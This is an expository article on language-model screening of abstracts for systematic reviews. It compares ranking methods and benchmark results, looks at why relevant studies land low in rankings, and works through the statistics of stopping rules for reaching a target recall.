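# Language-model screening of abstracts for systematic reviews: missed studies and where to stop in a ranked list

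## How abstracts are screened, ranked and cut off

A systematic review gathers every study that bears on a clearly stated question and meets criteria fixed in advance, then combines their findings. Doctors and policy makers use such reviews for questions that no single study can answer. A database search typically returns thousands of results, nearly all of them irrelevant, which reviewers screen by reading titles and abstracts. Review teams increasingly give part of this screening to large language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which can score an abstract against written criteria or decide whether to include it. This can save weeks of reading, but a relevant study may be among the abstracts that nobody reads.

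### From database search to full text

Screeners work on records. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a widely adopted guideline for reporting reviews, defines a record as the title or abstract (or both) of a report indexed in a database. A report is a document about a study, and a study is an investigation, such as a clinical trial. One trial can produce several reports, such as the main results, a protocol and a later paper on side effects. Missing a record therefore does not always mean missing the study, though it does for a small trial with a single publication.

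The team first writes criteria for which patients, treatments and kinds of study to include. It then searches several databases and removes duplicates. Screeners read the title and abstract of each remaining record and discard those that fail the criteria. The team reads the full text of the rest and makes the final decision. The number of records falls steeply along the way. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, tested models on a review of the early symptoms that precede psychosis. The review team started with 7,741 abstracts, sent 659 on to full-text reading and kept 71 for the analysis.

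The traditional safeguard is dual screening, in which two people judge each record independently and then resolve their disagreements. Cochrane (2022), an organisation that produces health reviews and sets standards for them, teaches this for both abstracts and full texts, to reduce error and bias. Its handbook is slightly more lenient. In a passage Booth quotes in *Study Selection*, it requires two people to make the final decision on the full text but allows one person to do the first pass through the abstracts. The obvious reason for leniency is time. Godhwani and Benrimoh estimate that an experienced reviewer takes about 30 seconds per abstract, so two people would need a combined 167 hours or so to screen 10,000 records, not counting the time to resolve disagreements. They cite one team that took 189 days to double-screen 14,923 records.

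### Why the two errors differ in cost

A screener can make two kinds of error. One is keeping an irrelevant record, which wastes time but is corrected when someone fetches and reads the paper. The other is a false exclusion, which means rejecting a relevant record or ranking it too low to be reached. Later screening steps can't correct a false exclusion because they only cover the records that earlier steps kept. The team may still find the study another way, such as by checking the reference lists of included papers, but it can't rely on this.

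Nobody has settled how much worse a false exclusion is than a false inclusion. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, suggest weighting a false exclusion ten times as heavily, unless a review team has reason to choose another figure. Among the 29 papers they examined, one used a ratio of thirty to one, and none of the five that reported workload savings included a penalty for lost evidence. The right ratio depends partly on whether a missed study would change the review's conclusion, and many missed studies would not change it.

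False exclusions are also hard to notice. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all excluded the same 209 records, so the team never fetched the full texts. The team had no particular reason to recheck those records until a later run with the model GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. When the researchers reread the 13 abstracts, they found that 11 were clearly out of scope, but two should have gone to full-text reading. By then the team had fixed its set of papers, and it never established whether the two were eligible.

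### Three ways to bring in software

The first approach was active learning, in which people start screening, a model learns from their decisions what relevant records tend to look like, and the software moves the most promising unread records to the front. The software retrains the model after each new batch of decisions. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes two uses of the ranked list. A team can read the whole list, in which case the only gain is that full-text work can start while others are still screening the lower-ranked records. Or it can stop partway and discard the rest unread. Only stopping early reduces the number of abstracts that people read, but it also adds the risk of losing a study below the cut-off, the rank or score at which reading ends. Sometimes the cut-off depends on the budget. In *Cost-effectiveness of Microsoft Academic Graph with machine learning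 for automated study identification*, Shemilt, Arno and colleagues (2024), who maintained a continuously updated map of COVID-19 research, had staff time for only the top 1,500 records in one part of their study.

A language model can also rank records without any screening decisions to learn from, which researchers call zero-shot ranking. The team describes what it wants, the model scores each record, and the software sorts by score. *Neural Rankers for Effective Screening Prioritisation in Medical Systematic Review Literature Search* (2022) tested the idea with an earlier generation of language models. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) averaged the inclusion probabilities from two models and sorted 3,233 papers by the result. The researchers placed the cut-off at 0.90, the "elbow" where the probabilities begin to drop quickly, and kept 569 papers.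 Measured against a consensus of human screeners, this caught about 91% of the relevant papers. The researchers considered that excellent for a quick survey of software tools, but it might not be enough for a review of a drug's safety.

The third way uses no ranked list. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) describes the simplest version, a basic form of zero-shot screening in which the model receives the title, the abstract and the criteria and returns "include" or "exclude". If the team accepts the answers as they stand, nobody reads the excluded records, just as nobody reads the records below the cutoff in a ranked list.

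### One example and its measures

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, meaning that careful abstract screening would keep them. A model ranks the records. The team reads the top 1,500, finds 90 relevant ones and stops. The 8,500 unread records include the other 10 relevant ones. The team has read 1,410 irrelevant records and avoided reading 8,490.

The table sets this result beside that of a useless program that excludes everything. "Kept" here means kept for a person to read.

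| Measure | Definition | Team reads the top 1,500 | Program excludes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all records that are relevant | 1% | 1% |
| Recall (in medical papers, sensitivity) | Share of relevant records found | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of kept records that are relevant | 6% | undefined |
| Specificity | Share of irrelevant records correctly excluded | 85.8% | 100% |
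| Work saved | Share of records nobody has to read | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all records correctly kept or excluded | 85.8% | 99% |

A precision of 6% is six times the prevalence, even though it looks low. If the team had read 1,500 records at random, it would have found about 15 relevant ones.

Accuracy is misleading when few records are relevant. The useless program, which excludes every record, scores 13 points higher than the useful ranking because 99 records in 100 are irrelevant and it classifies all of those correctly. Real evaluations have the same problem. Madeyski and colleagues reworked the results of a benchmark in which the small model gemma:7b scored 96.17% for accuracy but found none of the 172 relevant records. Godhwani and Benrimoh report 98.6% accuracy for Gemini Flash on the psychosis review, where it found 15 of the 71 studies in the final analysis. Excluding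 all 7,741 abstracts would have scored 99.1%. Specificity has the same weakness, as does work saved when it is reported without recall.

Recall depends on which records count as relevant. The reference standard, meaning the decisions against which researchers score a screener, can be the set of records that people kept after reading abstracts or the smaller set that they kept after reading full texts. The choice can change the result a great deal. On the smaller of the two reviews that Godhwani and Benrimoh used, with 821 abstracts, GPT-5 kept 109 of the 191 records that people had sent to full-text reading, a recall of 57%. With the same answers, it kept 57 of the 63 records in the final review, a recall of 90%. People had rejected most of the 82 records that GPT-5 missed by the first standard after reading their full texts.

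### The cut-off inside a yes-or-no answer

In a ranked list, the cut-off is visible as the point where reading stopped. When a model instead gives a one-word answer for each abstract, the wording of the prompt, the written instructions to the model, helps set the cut-off. Godhwani and Benrimoh gave the model grok-4-fast the original criteria of the psychosis review, and it found 31 of the 71 final studies, with a recall of 43.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. They then regrouped the criteria under headings such as population and outcome, and reworded them to favour inclusion. The same model then found 60 of the 71 studies, raising recall to 84.5%, but specificity fell to 74.9%. The number of records it kept from outside the final set rose from 159 to 1,896, or about 60 extra records for each additional study found. Reading further down a ranked list involves a similar trade-off. Because the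 criteria were regrouped and reworded at the same time, the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

Other systems ask the model to rate each abstract and keep those that meet an explicit threshold. In an experiment reported by Madeyski and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 rated 448 abstracts for a software engineering review, 148 of them relevant. Keeping only those rated 5 or higher lost 35 relevant abstracts. Lowering the threshold to 4 reduced the loss to 20 but raised the number of irrelevant abstracts kept from 27 to 68. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a larger test in the same field, also shows that recall and precision change with the threshold. The browser tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) lets users move the threshold after the model has scored the records.

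In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) had several models vote on each record and varied the number of votes needed to keep it. One setting caught every relevant record in their test set, with a precision of 27.5%. A stricter setting raised precision to 41.1% while keeping recall at 98% or higher.

A bare "include" or "exclude" also doesn't show how close the decision was. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) points out that an uncertain "include" leads to the same action as a certain one. The same is true of an uncertain "exclude", but the consequences are worse. The paper adds a third label, "maybe", for records where the model's probabilities for the two answers are close together. Someone then has to set an additional threshold for how close they must be.

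### Why the team cannot compute its recall

Recall in the running example could be calculated as 90% only because the example stated that 100 relevant records existed. The team at rank 1,500 does not have that number. It knows that it has read 1,500 records and found 90 relevant ones, which is enough to work out precision and work saved. With the same 90 records found, recall is 98.9% if the unread pile holds one more relevant record, 90% if it holds ten, and 60% if it holds sixty.

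Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) describe the cut-off problem in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*. The true recall stays uncertain until people have screened every record, and by then they have saved no work. They also warn against taking published savings at face value, because many of the figures come from finished reviews and show what a team would have saved by stopping at the last relevant record. A team in the middle of a new review doesn't know where that record is, so it needs a stopping rule, preferably one tied to a target recall, such as 95%, and a stated level of confidence. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, found that the approaches then in use lacked robust rules of this kind.

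Reviewers can check for missed studies by reading a random sample of the discarded records, but the sample may well contain none, because relevant records are so rare among them. In the running example, a random 500 of the 8,500 unread records would contain none of the ten missed studies about 55% of the time.

Zabaleta and Lin ran such a check on a real review. They chose the voting setting that had missed nothing on a test set of 1,800 records, at most 52 of them relevant, and applied it to 40,981 more. The models excluded 36,816. The researchers read a random 500 of those and found two that abstract screening should have kept. They describe this rate, 0.4%, as low, but across all the excluded records it amounts to about 147 missed, compared with 1,819 that the process found. That puts recall near 93%, rather than the 100% of the test set. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on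 two records. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or from roughly 18 missed records to 530, so recall could be anywhere between 77% and 99%. The researchers would have to read more of the excluded records to narrow that range.

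## Where relevant studies land in language-model rankings

A team that stops partway down a ranked list misses any relevant records below that point. In published tests, language models place most relevant records near the top and a few very far down. The top fifth of a list usually holds about 80 to 90% of the relevant records. Finding all of them requires screening roughly 40 to 50% of the list on average, and 96% in the worst case described below.

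### From written criteria to a ranked list

The simplest method gives each record one score for how well its abstract matches the review's criteria. Its weakness is that when the model can choose from only a few values, many records get the same score and have to be ordered some other way.

*LGAR* (Jaumann, Wiedholz and Friedrich, 2025) uses a second ranker to break ties. A language model (Llama 3.3 in the main tests) reads the review's title, research questions and criteria, and scores each abstract from 0 (certain exclusion) to 19 (certain inclusion). A smaller ranking model, monoT5, then compares each abstract with the review's title and reorders only the records that share a score.

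Most records score 0, so the second ranker matters most for relevant records that the first model wrongly scored 0. It determines whether they land at the top or the bottom of the largest group of tied records. When the researchers ordered tied records randomly instead, the share of the list that reviewers would have to read to find every relevant record rose from 39% to 57% on one collection of reviews and from 51% to 59% on another.

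Another design asks a separate question for each criterion. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2024), in *A question-answering framework for automated abstract screening using large language models*, built a ranking this way:

1. GPT-3.5 turns the review's criteria into at most five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the study used qualitative methods.
2. For each abstract, the model answers every question "positive", "negative" or "neutral" (too little information) and usually explains why.
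3. A smaller language model converts each answer into a number from 0 to 1, according to how affirmative the text is.
4. The software averages that number with a measure of how close the question and the abstract are in meaning.
5. It averages the results over all the questions, then averages the total with the closeness of the abstract to the full paragraph of criteria.

With *K* questions, answer scores *a*, question similarities *c* and overall similarity *C*, the final score is

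$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k + c_k}{2} + C\right]$$

This formula gives a quarter of the weight to the model's answers and three quarters to how similar the abstract and the criteria are in topic.

When criteria are joined by "or", the method ranks an eligible study lower for correct answers than for uncertain ones. Suppose a review accepts studies of any one of three tests, and GPT-3.5 writes a separate question for each test. A study of one test scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 if the model answers all three questions correctly, but 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 if it gives uncertain answers about the other two tests.

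Sujau, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Disease Model Parameter Extraction*, wrote four questions by hand for each topic and had GPT-4o mini answer each one "definitely yes" (0.95), "probably yes" (0.75), "probably no" (0.25) or "definitely no" (0.05). A record's score is the average of its four answers, so one doubtful answer lowers its rank without sending it to the bottom. In one example, for a review of rainfall and Rift Valley fever, an abstract described surveys of mosquito larvae in dry and rainy seasons. The model answered "definitely yes" to three questions and "probably no" to the one about measuring the disease or its carriers, which gives a score of 0.775.

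### How deep the last relevant record lies

Jaumann and colleagues compared their system with the question method, running both on the same language model. They used two public collections, SYNERGY (26 reviews, mostly in medicine and psychology) and TAR2019 (31 medical reviews of four types). In both, a record counts as relevant if the finished review included it. The table gives averages over the reviews in each group.

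| Reviews | Recall in top 20%, questions | Recall in top 20%, LGAR | Share read to find all, questions | Share read to find all, LGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNERGY (26) | 80.5% | 81.9% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| TAR2019, treatments (20) | 83.8% | 88.4% | 50.2% | 38.1% |
| TAR2019, diagnostic tests (8) | 85.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% | 42.7% |
| TAR2019, qualitative (2) | 71.0% | 98.2% | 49.6% | 19.9% |
| TAR2019, prognosis (1) | 85.4% | 93.8% | 55.4% | 67.2% |

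Both systems are far better than keyword matching, which found 54% of relevant records in the top fifth of the list on SYNERGY and 60% on TAR2019. But finding more relevant records early does not guarantee reaching the last one sooner. On the prognosis review, LGAR had found more relevant records by the 20% mark, yet it needed a further 12% of the list to reach the last one. Bigger models did not clearly help. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model did no better overall than Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, and asking the model to reason step by step did not consistently improve results.

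The original version of the question method, which used GPT-3.5, placed 98.4% of the prognosis review's relevant records in the top half of the list, leaving only about three of roughly 190 below the midpoint. The last of them was about 70% of the way down. The method performed poorly on two of the eight diagnostic reviews. Akinseloyin and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a team could discard the bottom half of the list, since recall at that point averaged about 95%, though they called for larger validation studies. Average recall was slightly lower across the diagnostic reviews, at 94%, and a team whose own review is one of the hard ones could miss a larger share of relevant studies than these averages suggest.

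In Sujau's tests too, finding the last few relevant records took much more screening. The team ranked 2,905 records on rainfall and four diseases that spread from animals to people, and counted a record as relevant if people had kept it after reading the abstract. The top 20% held between 83% and 100% of the relevant records, depending on the disease. When the team raised the target recall from 95% to 100%, their measure of work saved fell from 78% to 61% for Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, from 72% to 42% for leptospirosis and from 70% to 27% for Rift Valley fever. The Rift Valley fever list had 63 relevant records, so finding the last three removed more than half of the saving. The measure did not fall for Ebola because it had only 14 relevant records, and finding at least 95% of 14 means finding all of them.

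### GPT-5 on 25 Cochrane reviews

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) studied ranking in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, whose subtitle states that people still need to review all abstracts. They took the 25 most recent Cochrane reviews with at least five included studies, as of May 2025, and repeated each review's database searches, keeping only abstracts in English. This left between 152 and 39,132 abstracts per review, and 144,120 in total. The finished reviews had included 1,123 of these publications, which the researchers split into 535 main reports of results and 588 supplementary publications, such as protocols, interim findings and subgroup analyses.

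GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model from August 2025, ranked each list by likelihood of inclusion. In the prompt, the researchers asked whether the abstract reported a randomised trial, set out the review's criteria for patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes, and gave one example, the main report of the review's largest trial. Before the test, they decided to call a tool highly useful if it put every eligible study in the top 500 or the top 15%.

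GPT-5 fell well short of that standard. The top 15% of its ranking contained 425 of the 535 main reports (79.4%) and 383 of the 588 supplementary publications (65.1%). The other 315 publications, 28% of the total, were below the cut-off. The lowest-ranked main report ranked below 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked supplementary publication ranked below 96%.

The researchers also tested ASReview, an open-source active-learning program, on the ten most recent of the reviews. They started it with three included abstracts per review, then labelled up to 500 records in the order the program presented them. The ten lists held 80,298 abstracts and 419 included publications. ASReview had found 89% of those publications when labelling stopped, leaving 46 still to find.

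Sung and colleagues conclude that neither tool is reliable enough for people to leave the lower-ranked abstracts unread. The data support this for GPT-5 with a cut-off at 15%, which found 79.4% of the main reports and missed one in five. LGAR performed similarly, finding 72 to 77% of relevant records in the top 10% and 82 to 88% in the top 20%, so one bad prompt doesn't explain GPT-5's result. The comparison is inexact because Sung's team pooled all the publications and Jaumann's averaged over reviews.

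The argument that teams should read the whole list, not just more than the top 15%, rests mainly on the 96% figure. Each review has its own criteria, so GPT-5 ranked the abstracts for each review separately, and the figure probably describes the worst-placed publication in one review. (The accompanying count of 138,355 abstracts is 96% of the 144,120 total, rounded down.) It does not mean that all 25 teams would have had to read 96% of their lists, and the pooled percentages don't show how many of the 25 rankings put every relevant publication in the top 15%.

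The lowest-ranked relevant record also tends to fall further down the list as the number of relevant records grows. A hypothetical ranker that placed 99% of relevant records perfectly and the other 1% at random would misplace about 11 of 1,123, and the deepest of those would lie, on average, 92% of the way down its list. In a review with 45 relevant records, the average here, the same ranker would have a 64% chance of misplacing none. GPT-5 did much worse than this hypothetical ranker, as the 28% below the cut-off shows, but either could rank a relevant record very low.

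The 500-record limit makes the ASReview result harder to interpret. For any list longer than 3,333 abstracts, 500 records is less than the 15% allowed to GPT-5. Across the ten reviews, the researchers read at most 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts, or about 6%, and found 89% of the included publications. This appears stronger than GPT-5's result, though the mix of reviews was different. The program was still learning when the researchers stopped, and they acknowledge that they might have found the remaining 46 publications by reading a reasonable number of further abstracts. The test therefore shows that 500 records were too few, but not how many would have been enough.

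The researchers refined a single GPT-5 prompt over several rounds and then used the same template for every review. They accept that a better one may exist. The example abstract in the prompt may not have helped. Jaumann and colleagues found that adding one relevant and one irrelevant example to their prompt made LGAR's rankings slightly worse overall, possibly because two abstracts can't represent a whole review. A prompt also can't hold 39,132 abstracts, so the researchers had to merge the results of many smaller batches, and the main text of the letter does not explain how. If the batches were not on a common scale, merging them could have pushed some records down the list.

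Finally, more than half of the targets were supplementary publications. A team that finds a trial's main report can usually trace its protocol through the trial's registration number or by searching for its authors, so missing the protocol in the ranked list doesn't necessarily mean missing the trial. A highly ranked protocol can also lead a team to a main report that ranked low. Recall would therefore probably be higher if counted by study rather than by publication. But excluding supplementary publications only raises recall from 72% to 79%, still far from the goal of finding everything.

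A team can't tell in advance whether a relevant study lies near the bottom of its own ranked list, so a fixed percentage chosen beforehand gives it no assurance against missing one. This doesn't rule out stopping rules that use what the team finds as it reads, which the next section covers.

### Pseudo-labels and a much deeper cut-off

Akinseloyin, Jiang and Paladel (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Weakly Supervised Active Learning for Abstract Screening Leveraging LLM-Based Pseudo-Labeling*, they reported that their method could spare reviewers 42 to 43% of the screening while keeping nearly every relevant record. They tested it on the 20 treatment reviews and eight diagnostic reviews of TAR2019, 66,677 abstracts in all.

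The method starts from the question-based ranking, this time averaging the scores of three inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). The software labels the top 2.5% of records as relevant and the bottom 2.5% as irrelevant. It then trains a simple classifier on these pseudo-labels, which are guesses that stand in for human decisions. The classifier sorts every record into "include" or "exclude", and people read only the records marked "include". Running the language models on the whole collection cost $66.

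Recall averaged 99.8% on the treatment reviews and 99.4% on the diagnostic ones, and exceeded 95% in each of the 28 reviews. An earlier method, which set its threshold using a separate group of reviews, had saved 28% of the screening work on treatment reviews and 35% on diagnostic ones.

One comparison in the study helps explain the high recall. When the researchers trained the same classifier on the same top and bottom records, but with true labels instead of guessed ones (pseudo-labels), recall fell to 30% on the treatment reviews and 14% on the diagnostic ones. They attribute the advantage of pseudo-labels to balance, since half of the training examples count as relevant. Put another way, many records in the top 2.5% are on the right topic but fail some criterion, and wrongly calling them relevant raises recall by teaching the classifier to keep almost anything on that topic. The classifier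 therefore keeps so many records that people still have to read 56 to 58% of them all.

Most of the disagreement with Sung and colleagues comes from how far down the ranked list people read. Sung's team measured what a reader would find in the top 15%, while Akinseloyin's method has people read nearly four times as much. Within a single system, LGAR, recall on TAR2019 rose from 77% after a tenth of the list to 88% after a fifth and 96% after half.

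The two teams also set different targets, so both sets of results can be right. Akinseloyin and colleagues counted a review as a success if recall reached 95%, whereas Sung and colleagues required every included publication. A review with 100 relevant records, one of them near the bottom of the ranking, would meet the first target but fail the second.

The reviews also differ in age. The TAR2019 benchmark dates from 2019, and Jaumann and colleagues warn that language models may have seen parts of such reviews during training, which would make the rankings look better than they would on a new question. At least the newest of Sung's reviews were at most a few months old when GPT-5 appeared, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training.

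The method succeeded in all 28 reviews, which is encouraging but does not amount to the "guarantee" that the 2025 study describes. The method does not measure recall while a review is under way. Even if the 28 were a random sample of future reviews, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one new review in ten failing to reach 95% recall. All 28 are also medical reviews of just two types, and the group had already tested its scoring method on the same collection in 2024.

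The same pseudo-labels can start an active-learning process, in which people's decisions gradually correct the guesses. On one review with 8,963 records and 53 included studies, this reached 95% recall after 366 human decisions, compared with 549 for the best alternative way of starting. On another, it took 80 decisions, compared with 179. These figures cover only the decisions needed to reach 95% recall and exclude the search for the last few studies, where screening effort rose most steeply in the other experiments.

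### Why relevant records sink

Sung and colleagues looked for a pattern in the low-ranked publications and said the cause of the low rankings was unclear. Other experiments give some direct evidence of the cause, most of it about how rankers compute their scores.

Ties are the best-documented cause. LGAR's random-order experiment measured their effect directly, and they probably also explain part of the gap between two prompting methods in Sujau's study. With the same model and records, one overall prompt put between 40% and 87% of the relevant records in the top fifth, compared with 83% to 100% for separate questions. The overall prompt allowed only five answers, from "definitely include" to "definitely exclude", so it produced far more ties than an average over four questions. Sujau and colleagues also wrote the questions after people had finished screening, which may have fitted them to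 the known answers. The gap therefore may not mean that a model judges better when it takes one criterion at a time. Jaumann's team, with a larger model and a 20-point scale, generally got better rankings from one overall score than from separate questions.

Sujau's system broke ties by putting longer texts first, because the researchers assumed that longer entries were more likely to be relevant. A relevant record with a short abstract would therefore rank low among records with the same score, and one with only a title would go to the bottom of that group. In the 2024 question method, a title that leaves every question open should earn "neutral" answers, worth half a point each. That would put the record above clear misfits and below abstracts that meet most of the criteria. How much a missing abstract lowers a record's rank thus depends on the scoring rule, and these experiments did not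 measure the effect separately.

Akinseloyin's team also measured how often GPT-3.5 answered individual questions wrongly, checking 400 answers about the diagnostic reviews against a majority vote of one person and three stronger models. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority on 67% of the answers, and the person did so on 72%. The generated questions for these reviews also had the lowest average quality of the four review types, 1.5 out of 2, on a scale that marked down incomplete, redundant and wrongly split "or" questions. The researchers suspect that the low question quality is why their question method did worse on diagnostic reviews than simply comparing each abstract with the criteria, before they added the similarity scores. They did not fix the questions and rerun the ranking, so the size of the effect is unknown.

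Some low-ranked records may be ranked correctly but mislabelled as relevant in the reference standard. After Sujau's ranking, a senior reviewer looked at records where the model and the original screeners disagreed and changed 40 of the human decisions. The screeners had wrongly kept 11 of these records and wrongly rejected the other 29. The reviewer worked alone and could see the model's reasoning, which may have influenced some of the changes.

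The evidence on whether supplementary publications rank lower than main reports is mixed. Sung and colleagues write that similar proportions of the two ranked low, but with GPT-5, 35% of supplementary publications fell below the top 15%, compared with 21% of main reports. In the ASReview test, 11% of each kind remained unfound. GPT-5 may have ranked supplementary publications lower because its only example was a main report, and a protocol's abstract, which has no results, looks different. ASReview could learn from each protocol that the researchers marked as relevant. This explanation is a guess, since the two tests used different numbers of reviews and different cut-offs.

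Jaumann and colleagues suggest that many abstracts lack the information needed to judge every criterion, which could explain why separate questions add noise, but they did not count how often this happened. Both of their collections define relevance by the finished review, so the eligibility of some included papers may have been clear only from the full text. A careful person would keep such a record and check the full text, while a model that treats missing information as a failed criterion would rank it low.

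Unusual vocabulary may also lower a relevant study's rank. In *Combining Large Language Model Classifications and Active Learning for Improved Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, Greijn and colleagues report that in early trials, models sometimes lacked the background to understand technical jargon that a human reviewer might know. When all the criteria were in one prompt, a model might also apply three of four correctly and ignore the last. They don't report how often these errors occurred, and they studied include-or-exclude answers, so the effect on a record's rank is an inference.

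One way to separate these causes is to compare where several rankers place the same record. Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, use a suitable measure for active learning, the number of records people must screen before they reach a particular relevant paper. If a paper appears late with every model, its abstract is probably the cause. If it appears late with only one, the cause is more likely that model or its scoring rule, and a second ranker could recover the paper.

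## The statistics of stopping before the end of the list

In the running example, the team has found 90 relevant records and left ten among 8,500 unread ones. A random check of 500 unread records misses all ten about 55% of the time. If the check finds none, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 49 relevant records remain, because if there were 50, a random 500 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. Recall is then at least 90 out of 139, or about 65%. The check can seem to show more than this because 49 in 8,500 is under 0.6%, which sounds negligible. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a starker example, in which 1% of a collection is relevant. Proving that missed relevant records make up at most 0.5% of that collection guarantees a recall of only 50%.

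They also prove that a team must read some of the unread records to put a limit on the number of relevant ones it missed. No matter how many of the kept records the team labels, those labels would be the same even if every unread record were relevant.

### Estimating the total from a first sample

Deciding when to stop by estimating the number of relevant records at the start fails. In this method, the team reads a random sample before any ranking, uses the number of relevant records in it to estimate the total, and later stops once it has found 95% of that estimate. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen illustrate the problem with a collection of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a first sample of 1,000.

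On average the sample contains 25 relevant records, each representing 20 in the collection. If it contains 24, the team estimates a total of 480, stops after finding 456, and ends with a recall of 91%. If it contains 28, the team estimates 560 and needs to find 532 before stopping, but the collection has only 500, so it reads everything. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen put the chance of falling short of 95% recall at 48% and the chance of saving no work at 29%, which leaves a 23% chance that the method succeeds. The true chance looks slightly lower, at about 16%, because the method succeeds only when the sample contains 25 or 26 relevant records. With 27, the team would need to find 513, which is also more than the collection has.

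When relevant records are rare, enlarging the sample reduces the margin of error only slowly. In an earlier project with 804,919 search results, the first sample gave an estimate of about 400 relevant records, plus or minus 451. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that narrowing the margin to 5% of the estimate would have required screening 638,323 records. Lawyers use the same method, which they call the countdown method, to find documents for court cases. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, consider it seriously flawed, partly because it ignores chance variation in the first sample and can produce recall estimates above 100%.

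### A test on the unread records

Under Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule, the team reads down the ranked list until it thinks it has found enough relevant studies, then reads the remaining records in random order. A statistical test measures how unlikely the results from this random sample would be if recall were still below target.

Say the team found *r* relevant records in the ranked part, and *N* records were unread when it switched, an unknown number *K* of them relevant. It then draws *n* records at random and finds *k* relevant ones. Its recall is now (*r* + *k*) / (*r* + *K*). The null hypothesis, which the team hopes to reject, is that this is below the target recall *T*. That is true whenever *K* is greater than (*r* + *k*)/*T* − *r*, and the smallest whole number that qualifies is

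$$K_{\min} = \left\lfloor \frac{r+k}{T} - r + 1 \right\rfloor$$

The p-value is the probability of drawing *k* or fewer relevant records if exactly this many were left:

$$p = P(X \le k), \qquad X \sim \text{Hypergeometric}(N, K_{\min}, n)$$

The hypergeometric distribution describes drawing from a pile without putting anything back. A larger *K* would make so few hits even less likely, so ruling out the smallest *K* also rules out all the others. The team stops if *p* is below 5% and keeps drawing otherwise.

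When the draws produce no hits, *p* is close to (1 − *n*/*N*) raised to the power *K*<sub>min</sub>, and the number of draws needed is about

$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/K_{\min}}\right)$$

In the running example, 90 relevant records have been found. If five or more remain, recall is at most 90/95, or 94.7%, which is below 95%. Ruling out five among the 8,500 takes drawing about 3,830 records without finding a relevant one, nearly eight times the 500 drawn in the first check.

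The share of unread records that a team must sample depends almost entirely on how many relevant records it has already found. The figures in the table are for a 95% recall target, 95% confidence and no relevant records in the sample.

| Relevant records found so far | Remaining number to rule out | Share of unread records to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 45 | 3 | 63% |
| 90 | 5 | 45% |
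| 228 | 13 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 5.5% |

Two of these rows come from reviews that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used. One, in computer science, had 5,999 records, of which 47 were relevant. At the 95% target, the team would have found 45 relevant records and had 5,029 records unread. To show that it had reached the target, it would have to rule out that three or more relevant records remained unread, which takes roughly 3,200 random draws without finding one. Stopping right at the target would have skipped 84% of the records, but a team that has to show it got there can skip at most 31%. The other review, on proton beam therapy, had 4,108 records, of which 240 were relevant. At the target, the team would have found 228 and had 3,369 records unread. It would have to rule out 13 or more remaining relevant records, which takes only about 700 random draws without finding one.

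Both figures are best cases because they assume the draws find nothing relevant, and each review still had relevant records left. The computer-science review had two, and the chance that 3,200 draws would miss both is about one in seven. A hit also raises the number to rule out. The team would need about 3,780 draws in total after one hit and about 4,080 after two, although by then it would have found everything. In the proton beam review, which had 12 left, 700 draws would miss them all only 6% of the time. A test that wrongly passes at most 5% of teams just below the target can't pass many teams just above it, so a team should read well past the point where it believes it has reached 95% before it starts drawing at random.

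The 25 Cochrane reviews that Sung and colleagues used included an average of 45 publications each, so the computer-science case is closer to the norm in medicine. For a review with 18 or fewer relevant records, the test saves almost no screening.

The test assumes nothing about the ranker, so a bad ranking gives the team more to read but doesn't make the test pass too easily. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tried it on a million random samples in six invented scenarios, the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%.

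A different sampling scheme could not do much better without further assumptions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of records that must be checked by any method that remains valid wherever the relevant records lie, including methods that choose each record based on the previous one. In the running example, with a 5% chance of each kind of error allowed, the limit is an average of 1,530 unread records when none of the unread records is relevant. The simple random check takes 3,830. A rule that regularly stops after a few hundred must therefore depend on an assumption about how the ranker orders records.

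### Treating the latest records as a random sample

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen offer a variant that relies on such a belief and needs no random draws. The software takes the latest stretch of records that people have read in ranked order, say the last 1,000, and treats it as a random sample of everything that was unread when that stretch began. It then computes the p-value as before, repeats this for every possible starting point, and keeps the lowest result. Teams can use this as a signal to begin random sampling, with a much looser threshold than 5%, or as a stopping rule.

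The variant assumes that the records ranked next are at least as likely to be relevant as those ranked later. If so, a long run without hits is stronger evidence that few relevant records remain than an equally long random sample without hits, and the test is conservative. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen consider this assumption reasonable, and in their trials on completed reviews the variant missed the target less often than the random version did.

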